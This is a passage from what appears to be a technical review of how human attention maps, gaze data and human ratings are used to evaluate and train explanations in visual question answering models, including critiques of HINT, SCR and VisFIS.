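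Wu and Mooney also tested the human-written reasons against the model. Grad-CAM, an attribution method, uses gradients to estimate how much each object contributed to an output. They applied it once to the model's answer and once to the human sentence, and dropped the sentence from training if the two sets of contributions were too different. About 30% of the human reasons could not be traced to the objects behind the answer. People may have cited evidence the model had not used, or, as Wu and Mooney acknowledge, the sentence-writing network may have failed to connect the words with the right objects.

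Three versions trained on about 15,000 sentences each show how little the outlines register such differences:

| Training | Similarity of the two Grad-CAM results | Distance from human outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.38 | 2.59 |
| Only sentences that pass the filter | 0.45 | 2.56 |
| The filter, plus training to make the two results match | 0.56 | 2.52 |

The similarity, which Wu and Mooney use to measure faithfulness, rose by almost half, while the distance from the outlines fell by less than 3%. The last version trained directly on that similarity, so its score overstates its faithfulness. The version closest to the outlines, with a distance of 2.41, trained on all of the roughly 29,000 sentences, unfiltered.

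### Search, selection and justification

The records differ mainly in what people knew when they made them.

| Record | What people had | What it mainly captures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiR-D and VQA-MHUG | the question | search, including dead ends | 1,422 and 3,990 questions |
| VQA-HAT | the question, the answer and a blurred image | selection of evidence, with some search | 59,849 questions |
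| VQA-X and ACT-X outlines | the answer and the whole image | justification after the fact | 12,000 outlines |

None of these methods directly records which parts of an image people use. People can look at something without using it, and can recognize a beach or a kitchen without fixating on any part of it. An outline leaves out regions the annotator checked and found unhelpful, but it shows what the annotator thinks should count as evidence. Outlines are the most suitable standard for an explanation meant to justify an answer. Gaze data are better for comparing how people and models find an answer, especially when the data include the order of fixations.

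Gaze datasets stay small because researchers need an eye tracker and have to calibrate it and test people one at a time, whereas an online worker needs only a browser. The 18 blocks of AiR-D, at 20 minutes each, would take one participant six hours. Participants' pay is not the obstacle. Sood and colleagues paid each person €20 for a session of 45 to 60 minutes, which comes to about €980 for 11,970 recordings, or 8 cents each.

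### Gaze and current vision-language models

*Gaze-to-text Generation* (2026) uses the older AiR-D eye-tracking data to try to work out which question a person was answering. GPT-4 rated the overlap between the reconstructed questions and the real ones below 3 out of 10. The low scores are unsurprising if people look at much the same things whatever the question.

New eye-tracking recordings cover other kinds of image. Salamatian and colleagues tracked 32 students answering yes-or-no questions about charts, where the evidence may be a single bar or legend entry, and found that the attention of vision-language models often fell elsewhere. The dataset has one map for each of its 4,638 questions, and each map comes from one person, so it can't be used to measure how well two people would agree on the same question.

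That figure matters for interpreting a model's score. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people describing the same photographs. Models that generate text with an LSTM, an older design, reached 81% to 89% of what the paper calls the human upper bound. Those that use a Transformer, as current models do, reached 47% to 74%. But this upper bound is the correlation between two individuals, which was only 0.272 on one task and 0.248 on the other. A map of what people have in common can score higher than that, as the Human Attention Network did on VQA-HAT. Under the same assumptions as before, the true ceiling for the first task is about $\sqrt{0.272} = 0.52$, and the best model scored 0.243, less than half of that.

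The LSTM models' maps were also diffuse, and they changed less than people's gaze did when the task changed from describing the scene to saying what someone in it was paying attention to. The Transformers' attention was sharper and changed more than people's gaze did. A diffuse map that covers the generally interesting parts of a photograph can therefore outscore one that changes with the task, much as the central blob did in 2016.

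Researchers can also ask a current model where it would look. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o and found that its answers broadly matched human gaze, though the study had only ten participants and 33 images. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B about 4,887 scenes. The models listed the places they would examine to find a given object or to remember the scene. Ten people had done each task while their eyes were tracked.

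When the object was present, Qwen's search points had a correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching and 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising. When the object was absent, the figures were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model could still partly predict where people would look for a missing bottle. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* found negative correlations with VQA-HAT, about -0.20, but these need not contradict the Qwen results. The models, tasks and human data all differ, and so does what is being compared. A model that names the places people would look at is predicting human gaze, and may have used other parts of the image for its own answer.

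Zhang also extracted attention weights from inside the two models. These matched people's gaze less well than the points the models had named, although they too shifted with the task in the same direction as the gaze. In the search task, the order of the named points had almost no relation to the order in which people looked.

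## People's ratings of explanations compared with people's maps

Mohseni and Ragan expected people who review finished explanations to prefer the ones that match their own logic and background knowledge. If that is right, comparing explanations with a reference that people supply in advance should give much the same results as asking a panel to rate them.

### Ten outlines in one mask

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tested this in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*. They built the same kind of weighted mask as Mohseni and Ragan had in 2018, by adding together ten people's outlines, but this time Mechanical Turk workers drew the outlines. The workers drew them on 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They often circled the faces of animals, so faces tend to have higher values than the rest of the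 body, whereas an ordinary outline gives every part of the animal the same value.

The researchers deleted everything outside the object's exact outline to remove the effects of unsteady hands. This also deletes marks that workers made on purpose. If several workers circled a dog's lead because it helped them recognise the dog, the finished mask would omit the lead, and a heat map that highlighted it would score lower.

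Many earlier scores turn a heat map into a yes-or-no mask before comparing it with the reference, and the result depends on the threshold for "yes". Mohseni and colleagues avoided this by comparing the values directly. If $h_i$ is the human mask's value at pixel $i$, $s_i$ is the heat map's value and $n$ is the number of pixels, then

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |h_i - s_i|$$

An invented photograph of a cat, divided into four parts of equal size, shows how much the choice of reference matters.

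| Part | Human mask | Plain outline | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Body | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tail | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Background | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The average difference is 0.3 from the human mask and 0.6 from the outline, so the same heat map scores 0.7 or 0.4.

Mohseni and colleagues state that the error is 1 when the two maps don't overlap, but a plain average of the differences can be much lower. If the cat fills a tenth of the picture and the heat map highlights a different tenth, the average difference is at most 0.2, because both maps are blank everywhere else. The scores must therefore depend on how the researchers normalised the maps, and they give no formula for that.

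### Two hundred raters

For the comparison with ratings, Mohseni and colleagues used 100 photographs of cats and dogs and the heat maps that Grad-CAM produced for one classifier. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers, told them the heat maps showed what the AI had used to make its decision, and asked "how good" the AI was at explaining the cat or dog. Each worker rated 14 maps from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded each worker's first four ratings as practice, leaving about 20 ratings per map.

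The ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with the scores against the human masks and 0.268 with the scores against plain outlines. Squaring these correlations shows that the mask scores account for 18% of the variation in ratings and the outline scores for 7%. As expected, people tend to prefer explanations that resemble their own, but most of the variation in ratings comes from something else.

Random noise probably isn't the main reason. Even if two workers' ratings of the same maps had a correlation of only 0.2, the average of 20 ratings would have a reliability of 0.83, and correcting for the remaining noise would raise 0.428 only to about 0.47. (This calculation and the next one do not come from the paper.)

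The correlation reported for outlines, 0.268, may be a misprint. In the paper's other two comparisons of this kind, the correlation equals the slope of the regression line, but for outlines the slope is 0.313 and 0.268 is the intercept. With either figure, the human masks match the ratings more closely than outlines do. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives a $t$-value of about 4.0 with 0.268 and 2.8 with 0.313. Collecting masks from ten people was therefore worthwhile, even though the scores based on masks and on outlines have a correlation of 0.896 with each other.

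### What swayed the raters

No worker rated any map below 3, although several maps scored under 0.3 against both references. Those maps were for photographs with more than one cat or dog, and they highlighted only one of the animals. Mohseni and colleagues treat the lack of low ratings as a sign of bias and suggest that the workers may not have been paying attention. The workers may also have been right, because one recognisable cat is enough to justify the label, while the references mark every cat.

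Raters also seemed to mind missing parts of the animal more than highlighted background, though the difference is much smaller in relative terms. Among maps that missed a lot of the animal, the regression line for the error falls by 0.306 from the lowest rating to the highest, which is 58% of its starting value. Among maps that highlighted a lot of background, it falls by 0.121, or 46%. The background errors were smaller at the lowest rating, so they had less room to fall.

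The last bias concerns appearance. LIME's maps consist of blocky patches, whereas Grad-CAM's are smooth. When Mohseni and colleagues had workers rate LIME's maps of the same photographs, they found that LIME received lower ratings, and that the relation between rating and error differed between the methods. They give these lines, with ratings from 0 to 1:

$$\text{LIME: error} = 0.789 - 0.428 \times \text{rating}$$

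$$\text{Grad-CAM: error} = 0.947 - 0.607 \times \text{rating}$$

According to the printed labels, workers were too generous to Grad-CAM, because at all but the highest ratings its maps had larger errors than LIME maps with the same rating. However, the line for LIME almost exactly matches the one that the paper's earlier results imply for Grad-CAM, where the score was $0.210 + 0.428 \times \text{rating}$. The two labels may have been swapped, in which case workers were too generous to LIME. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratings depend on the type of map than to say which type workers favour.

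### Ratings and reference sentences

Researchers at the University of Oxford made a similar comparison for written explanations in 2021. They had four systems, including rebuilt versions of the models by Park and colleagues and by Wu and Mooney, explain answers in VQA-X and two other datasets. Mechanical Turk workers first answered the question themselves, then read two explanations, one by a person and one by a system, without knowing which was which. They rated whether each explanation justified the answer (yes, weak yes, weak no or no) and noted any shortcomings. The researchers collected 19,194 ratings, up to three for each explanation.

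The instructions advised workers to think of their own explanation before reading the two they were shown. This gives each worker something to compare the two with, so the ratings should favour sentences that resemble what people would write. The table compares the ratings for VQA-X with three automatic measures of similarity to the human-written explanations. BERTScore, the only one of the three not used in the bird study, uses a language model's representations to compare the meanings of words in context.

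| System | Workers' rating (0–100) | BERTScore | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Oxford group's own | 71.5 | 87.0 | 22.1 | 74.1 |
| A system given only a list of detected objects | 67.1 | 85.7 | 19.2 | 52.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 65.4 | 84.6 | 19.7 | 82.7 |
| Wu and Mooney | 63.2 | 85.2 | 20.4 | 87.0 |

BERTScore puts the systems in nearly the same order as the workers did, with a rank correlation of 0.8. The correlation is 0.2 for METEOR and -0.8 for CIDEr, which gives its highest score to the system that people liked least. Four systems are too few to settle which measure is best, but they show that different measures of similarity to the human explanation can rank the same systems very differently.

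One photograph in the study shows a man playing frisbee. The human explanation was "he is about to catch one in his hand". Workers rated "he is throwing a frisbee" 0.67 out of 1 and "he is holding a frisbee" 0.22. Both sentences share two words with the human explanation, so a measure that counts shared words gives them the same low score.

Neither human ratings nor comparisons with reference explanations reliably identify explanations that depend little on the image. The researchers trained another system on the questions and answers alone. Its automatic scores were almost as good as those of the system that received a list of objects (a BERTScore of 85.3 compared with 85.7). Workers did not rate the system without images. They ranked the object-list system second on VQA-X, although the researchers concluded that it could not use visual information effectively. An explanation such as "there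 is a bed in the room" is true of nearly every photograph of a bedroom, so it will often match the reference and give a rater no reason to object. The bird watchers in the 2016 study had the same difficulty with sentences that were true of the whole species.

### A model that predicts ratings

Human ratings would be as reusable as a map if a model could predict them for new explanations. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a model, the PASTA-score, and a dataset to train it. According to a later revision of the paper, the dataset has 21,100 explanations of image classifiers' outputs. Some are heat maps, and others are lists of the concepts behind a prediction, such as "beak" or "wheel". Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

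Only 24 annotators produced them, all based in India and aged between 19 and 37. They received training in how the explanation methods work and attended weekly meetings, so they were no longer typical members of the public. (The paper puts each person's share at 147 explanations, but the total requires about 4,400.)

The first question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" The second was whether the annotators could trust the explanation. The average answers to the two questions differ by at most 0.02 points for every method with both figures in the paper's table, even though someone might trust an unexpected explanation because it reveals a flaw in the classifier. The annotators seem to have trusted explanations that matched their own. Their answers to both questions were almost uncorrelated with the results of tests that alter parts of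 the image and measure the effect on the classifier's output (correlations between about -0.05 and 0.11).

Kazmierczak and colleagues also had 15 of the annotators write down what made them recognise the object and draw boxes around the parts that helped. For explanations made of concepts, ratings rose slightly with similarity to the annotators' own words. For heat maps, ratings were related to the total amount of highlighting and to the amount outside the boxes, but not to the amount inside them. The heat map result is weak evidence that people do not rate by their own maps, because the amount inside a box depends on how large the box is and how bright the whole map is. The share of the highlighting that falls inside the boxes would have been a fairer test.

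The predictor itself has two stages. A vision-language model, which the researchers left unchanged, converts the explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network learns to turn those numbers and the predicted label into a rating. The test explanations came from photographs and explanation methods that were absent from the training data. To measure agreement, Kazmierczak and colleagues used weighted kappa:

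$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one source gives rating $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Values are read on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

On the question about consistency with one's own explanation, the best version of the predictor scored 0.471, compared with 0.849 for the annotators. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, the scores were 0.237 and 0.731. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because each annotator's rating was compared with the most common of five ratings that included their own. Five people picking ratings at random would match the most common one about 46% of the time, rather than 20%. A fairer comparison would have left out each annotator's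 own rating.

### When a predicted rating becomes the target

Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that their dataset may contain the annotators' biases, and a model that learns from the dataset would learn the biases too. They also ran an experiment in which this seems to happen. RISE is an attribution method that hides random parts of a photograph and weights each version by the classifier's score for it, $S_{\text{class}}$. The researchers mixed in the predicted human rating, $S_{\text{rating}}$:

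$$w = \lambda S_{\text{rating}} + (1 - \lambda) S_{\text{class}}$$

With a small $\lambda$, the heat maps focused slightly better on objects. With $\lambda = 1$, where the classifier's score no longer counts, the maps highlighted irrelevant areas and left out relevant ones. The predictor also gave higher ratings to large heat maps. The annotators had shown only a slight preference for large maps, with a correlation of -0.137 between how concentrated a map was and its consistency rating. A weak preference does little harm in an average of human ratings, but a method that searches for the highest predicted rating can exploit it in every map.

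Using the predictor to choose among existing heat maps appears safer. When the researchers picked the map with the highest predicted rating for each photograph, those maps scored about the same on a faithfulness test as the average map (0.063 compared with 0.058). Every candidate came from a method that analyzes the classifier, so the predictor could not generate a new map just to get a high rating from people.

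### Hidden names and locked answers

Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) took more care over how raters see explanations. Their paper, *VISEXMEM*, presents a system that checks whether a caption fits an image. The system divides the caption into small claims, finds the part of the image relevant to each, scores the claims and explains the result. Roy et al. compared its explanations with those of three other systems on 300 image-text pairs.

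Annotators saw the four explanations labelled A to D, without system names and in an order that changed from one pair to the next. They rated each explanation for correctness, support in the image, clarity and usefulness, and flagged any unsupported statement. The software then locked these answers and showed the image regions that some systems had highlighted, so that an impressive-looking box could not improve the rating of the text. In this second stage, annotators judged whether each region was the right one and whether it was enough to decide the claim.

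These precautions address only some of the influences that may have affected earlier ratings. A system's style can still reveal its identity, and annotators judged the regions after reading the text, so a persuasive sentence could raise the rating of its box. Annotators also did not draw regions of their own, so a very large box could earn full marks for sufficiency and be penalized only in the separate rating for accuracy.

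Three master's students did the rating, and all three rated the same 30 pairs so that Roy and colleagues could measure agreement:

| What the annotators judged | Mean kappa | Ratings within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 0.59 | 89.5% |
| Whether it contained unsupported content | 0.42 | not applicable |
| Highlighted regions | 0.58 | 86.9% |

Annotators agreed least on the yes-or-no judgment about unsupported content, though it might seem the most objective of the three. Part of the difference is technical, because the other two figures use weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less. The uncertainty is still far smaller than the gap between the weakest system, where annotators found unsupported content in 83.7% of explanations, and VisExMEM, where they found it in 10.3%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.1%, but with this much disagreement, its lead of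 about two points over VisExMEM is only weak evidence that it does better.

### Where the verdicts agree

Ratings and references agree most readily when the explanations differ greatly in quality. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared their predicted ratings with results from an earlier study, which had measured how far three kinds of heat map were from a model's imitation of human maps:

| Method | Distance from imitated human maps (lower is better) | Predicted rating (higher is better) |
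|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The two rankings agree only on last place, although the paper describes them as consistent. Guided Backpropagation is clearly the worst in both. RISE is much closer to the human maps than Grad-CAM is, but its predicted rating is slightly lower. Comparison with human maps is therefore an easy way to reject bad methods, but a weak basis for choosing between two decent ones.

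The remaining errors also differ between the two methods. Comparing an explanation with a reference lowers its score for including good evidence that the annotators left out, such as a dog's lead or a differently worded reason, and can lower it for omitting things the label doesn't require, such as the other cats in a picture. Raters can accept such explanations, but they may also accept a general statement that fits any bedroom, and the look or size of a heat map can influence them. Collecting both ratings and references for the same explanations helps to tell these errors apart. If a map scores badly against the reference but well with raters, a researcher can check whether it highlights valid evidence that the annotators missed or merely looks convincing. Different people should provide the ratings and the references, because someone who has just drawn a box around a cat's face may well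 prefer a heat map that highlights the face.

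## Training models on human maps, and the test with random maps

Human maps can also serve as training targets. If the maps mark good evidence, a model that learns to rely on that evidence should answer more questions correctly, and that improvement would be evidence that the maps are good. Two methods published in 2019 produced large improvements, but a control experiment in 2020 produced the same improvements with deliberately wrong maps.

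### A test set with different favourite answers

Researchers first needed a test that a model could not pass by guessing from the question. Ordinary VQA data is unsuitable because the most common answers are the same in the training and test sets. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data into VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors). They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions answered "white", and put each whole group into either the new training set or the new test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

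Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.06% on the ordinary split but 8.76% on VQA-CP. The Stacked Attention Network fell from 52.02% to 24.96%, and MCB fell from 59.71% to 36.33%.

Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a model answering from the image should recognise a black dog even if "white" was the most common answer in training. A gain on VQA-CP therefore looked like evidence of better visual grounding, meaning basing an answer on the relevant parts of the image.

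### How HINT uses a human map

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, started with UpDn, a VQA model that receives a photograph as a set of regions proposed by an object detector. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), uses the VQA-HAT maps to train a finished model further, in three steps.

1. **Human importance.** For each region $r$, compute the average value of the human map inside the region's box, $E_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $E_{\text{out}}$. The region's importance is

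$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

which is above 0.5 if the worker sharpened the region more than the rest of the picture.

2. **The model's sensitivity.** Compute how much the score of the correct answer, $o$, would change if the numbers describing the region, $P^r_i$, changed slightly:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

3. **Comparison.** Find the set $S$ of all pairs of regions that the human map and the model rank differently, and penalise the gap in sensitivity for each pair:

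$$L = \sum_{(r',\, r) \in S} \left|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The last term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, which keeps the model working on the questions.

In an invented example, the question is "Which game is being played?" and the photograph has three regions.

| Region | Human importance | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Court | 0.6 | 0.5 |
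| Crowd | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model ranks the racket below both the court and the crowd, but the worker ranked it first. The two misordered pairs add 0.4 and 0.2 to the loss, and training reduces this total of 0.6 by making the answer "tennis" depend more on the racket.

HINT always uses the sensitivity of the correct answer, even when the model would answer differently. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that nobody had marked evidence for wrong answers, and that correct evidence for a wrong answer is hard to define.

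With maps for about 6% of the VQA data, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Training the model's attention weights to follow the same maps did not improve accuracy, which was 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the later layers of a network need not use what the attention layer selects. When they masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer's score correlated at 0.48 with the gradient-based sensitivities and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

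### SCR and the wrong answers

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can rely on the right object and still answer wrongly. When asked what a man was eating, the UpDn model relied on the banana in the picture but answered "hot dog", because that answer was much more common in training.

Their method, usually called SCR, uses a set of six objects that probably includes the important one, rather than a full human ranking that the model must copy. It requires the correct answer to be at least as sensitive to one object in the set as to any object outside it. It then takes up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one and makes them less sensitive to that object, so that, for example, the banana supports the answer "banana" more than it supports "hot dog".

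Wu and Mooney tried three sources for the set of objects. SCR scored 49.5% on VQA-CP with people's written reasons from VQA-X, 49.1% with the VQA-HAT maps, and 48.5% with objects mentioned in the question or answer. The last source needs no human explanations, and the VQA-HAT maps improved on it by only 0.6 points.

### Wrong maps, same gain

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with inverted and random maps. For the inverted maps, they replaced each region's importance $s$ with $1 - s$. In the example above, this gives the crowd 0.8, the court 0.4 and the racket 0.1, so HINT would train the model to rely on the crowd. For the random maps, they gave each region a random number between 0 and 1, and either kept these numbers fixed or drew new ones in every pass through the training data.

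They trained HINT with the VQA-HAT maps and SCR with the written reasons, and averaged each result over five runs. UpDn without either method scored 84.0% on the training questions and 40.1% on the test questions.

| Importance of regions | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
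| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Each method's test scores differ by at most 0.2 points, and Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. The gain on VQA-CP is therefore not evidence that the human maps mark the right regions.

They also obtained the gain with no maps at all, by adding a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. If $p$ contains the model's scores, $y$ contains the correct ones, and BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions (binary cross-entropy), then the new loss is

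$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, this penalty gave 48.9%, which is better than HINT with human maps.

### How forgetting can raise a score

Shrestha and colleagues attribute all these gains to regularization, meaning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Every version in the table lost between 8 and 15 points of accuracy on the training questions. They hypothesize that the extra loss terms interfere with what the model has learned about common answers, which is an advantage on VQA-CP.

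The formula for the penalty suggests how this could work, although the paper does not discuss it. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss for a correct answer is lowest when its score is 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty also pushes down the highest scores the most, and on VQA-CP those often belong to the most common answers in training.

The results by type of question support this explanation:

| Version | Yes or no | Number | Other |
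|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human maps | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
| SCR, human reasons | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without maps | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from yes-or-no questions. The more common answer to these changes from "no" in the training set to "yes" in the test set. UpDn's 41.1% is worse than chance, so a model could improve a lot just by no longer being biased toward "no". Accuracy hardly improved on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects.

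If the methods had taught models to use the image, they should also have helped on ordinary VQA data, where the most common answers are the same in training and testing. But HINT with human maps lowered accuracy on that data from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain (from 62.85% to 63.38%), but for that test they also kept training on the questions without maps. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with maps, as they had for VQA-CP, the gain disappeared.

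In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) treat VQA-CP as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They found that researchers had designed almost all published methods to do well on VQA-CP's particular test set.

### What the human maps did change

Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three regions people considered most relevant. By this measure, models trained on human cues were still better grounded than the other versions, but 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were improperly grounded.

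That leaves 29.76% and 19.78% properly grounded. If a model receives 36 regions, as UpDn did in Wu and Mooney's experiments, a region chosen at random would be in the top three about 8% of the time. Both methods therefore did better than chance, but not by enough to show that the models usually answered from the regions people had marked.

The totals also obscure a difference between question types. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human reasons and 45.1% with random cues, but on yes-or-no questions it did better with random cues. Without a significance test for each type, this only hints that good cues help when a model can't gain by switching from "no" to "yes".

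Another reason not to conclude that the choice of regions never matters is that training barely changed which regions the models relied on. On VQA-CP, the rank correlation between UpDn's sensitivities and the human maps was 0.011. HINT raised it to 0.102 with human maps and lowered it only to -0.005 with inverted ones. A model that had learned to rely on the least relevant regions should have had a clearly negative correlation. The control shows that HINT's gain did not depend on correct maps, but it doesn't test what would happen if a model followed the maps closely.

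### Four ways to use marked evidence

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, tried to make better use of the annotations and adopted random supervision as a control. Their method, VisFIS, combines the ordinary answering loss with four objectives:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- **Uncertainty:** with only unimportant regions, it should spread its confidence evenly over the possible answers.
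- **Invariance:** unimportant regions should have no influence on the answer.
- **Alignment:** the model's sensitivities should resemble the annotated importance, as in HINT.

The questions came from three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-drawn scenes, so the objects each question concerns are known exactly. GQA has photographs with annotated objects, and the program that generated each question records which objects are needed to answer it. Only VQA-HAT has maps from people who marked evidence for a particular question. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

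| Dataset | UpDn alone | Random regions hidden | VisFIS | VisFIS, random importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.80 | 39.08 | 43.78 | 33.28 |
| GQA | 31.80 | 31.65 | 34.88 | 29.93 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.76 | 29.34 | 31.21 | 27.51 |

VisFIS passed the test that HINT failed, because random importance made the model worse than UpDn alone. VisFIS also did better on ordinary test questions from all three datasets. Ying and colleagues left yes-or-no and counting questions out of VQA-HAT, so the gain there could not come from switching between "yes" and "no".

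Random importance is a weak baseline here, however, because the sufficiency objective then trains the model to answer when the evidence may be hidden, and the uncertainty objective penalizes confidence when the evidence may be visible. A better comparison is the version that trains UpDn with random regions hidden, which needs no annotations. VisFIS beats it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The gain is smallest on VQA-HAT, where each score has a 95% margin of error of more than one point.

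Ying and colleagues tested the objectives separately on CLEVR-XAI. Alignment added 4.81 points to UpDn's score, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.08 and uncertainty 1.54. All four together added 6.98. More than half of the gain from sufficiency also appeared when random regions were hidden during training, so part of it was again regularization.

Training with VisFIS improved UpDn's accuracy without bringing its explanations closer to the human annotations. The rank correlation between the explanations and the annotated importance was about 0.29 before training with VisFIS and 0.23 after it. Across about four million predictions, Ying and colleagues found that agreement with the annotations was associated with correct answers only when the explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement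 to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, the chance barely changed with agreement. This does not prove that relying on the right region causes correct answers, since easy questions could produce both.

### When the model never receives the evidence

Another possible reason for weak results is that the necessary evidence never reaches the model. UpDn receives only the object detector's output, and the detector may miss the relevant object or misidentify it. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of GQA training questions and 26% of the shifted test questions came with all the information they required. If the detector mistakes a cow for a rock, training a model to rely on that region teaches it to answer "cow" when its input describes a rock.

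The usual way of matching annotations to regions adds more errors because it checks only whether the boxes overlap. This method marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant. When Reich and Schultz also required the regions to have the right content, the average fell to 2.6.

They corrected both problems in the training data. They described every region in words, so that they could read and edit the descriptions, and inserted missing objects. For testing, they left the detector's output unchanged but selected the questions for which it contained all the evidence. The table gives each method's gain or loss on those questions in the shifted test set, compared with UpDn trained on the same data without the method. AttAlign trains the attention weights directly, as Selvaraju and colleagues had tried.

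| Method | Uncorrected training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +6.30 |
| AttAlign | -0.67 | +3.63 |
| SCR | +0.21 | +1.80 |
| HINT | -1.09 | +1.63 |

Reich and Schultz conclude that earlier evaluations substantially underestimated these methods. Their results support this for VisFIS and AttAlign. The correction itself helped just as much, raising UpDn's score from 55.92% to 62.54% without any grounding method. Part of the problem was therefore bad input, which training on human maps cannot correct.

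The experiments had no condition with random importance, but they did compare two levels of cue quality on the corrected data. Every method gained more when the cues had to match in content as well as position, which is some evidence that correct cues matter. The difference was 2.44 points for VisFIS but less than one point for HINT and SCR. Even on the corrected data, HINT reduced the accuracy of LXMERT, a more powerful model, by about two points.

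The correction brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. In the comparable test, VisFIS scored 28.62% and UpDn alone 28.56%. Reich and Schultz point out that the available object labels for those photographs cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and that a heat map does not identify which object the worker meant. People's questions also often depend more on common sense than on a named object. These difficulties make VQA-HAT a poor test of the methods, but they also mean that the best results for training on marked evidence come from annotations that a question generator supplied.

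### A question that requires the image

In a second paper that year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that VQA-CP and similar tests do not require grounding. They sorted UpDn's answers by whether the model had relied on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP, it answered 36.15% of questions correctly with bad grounding and 14.16% correctly with good grounding. LXMERT's results were similar. Since models can answer correctly with or without good grounding, a change in accuracy is an unreliable sign of a change in grounding.

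Their framework treats every correct answer with bad grounding as a shortcut. That seems too strict, since a model may rely on good evidence that nobody marked. But their proposed test, GQA-AUG, largely avoids the problem by changing the evidence. For example, it keeps the question of which animal is in the picture, replaces "cat" with "dog" in the description the model receives, and checks whether the answer changes.

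UpDn scored 40.09% on the original questions and 16.27% on the altered ones. When the researchers corrected its training data as in their earlier paper, its score on the altered questions rose to 64.36%, while its score on the originals hardly changed (41.67%). Only about 3% of the altered questions received correct answers that were badly grounded. Neither a central blob nor a preference for "yes" would improve the score on this test. The test is limited because the model's input consists of words about objects, which are much easier to alter convincingly than a photograph.

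### Maps from a vision-language model

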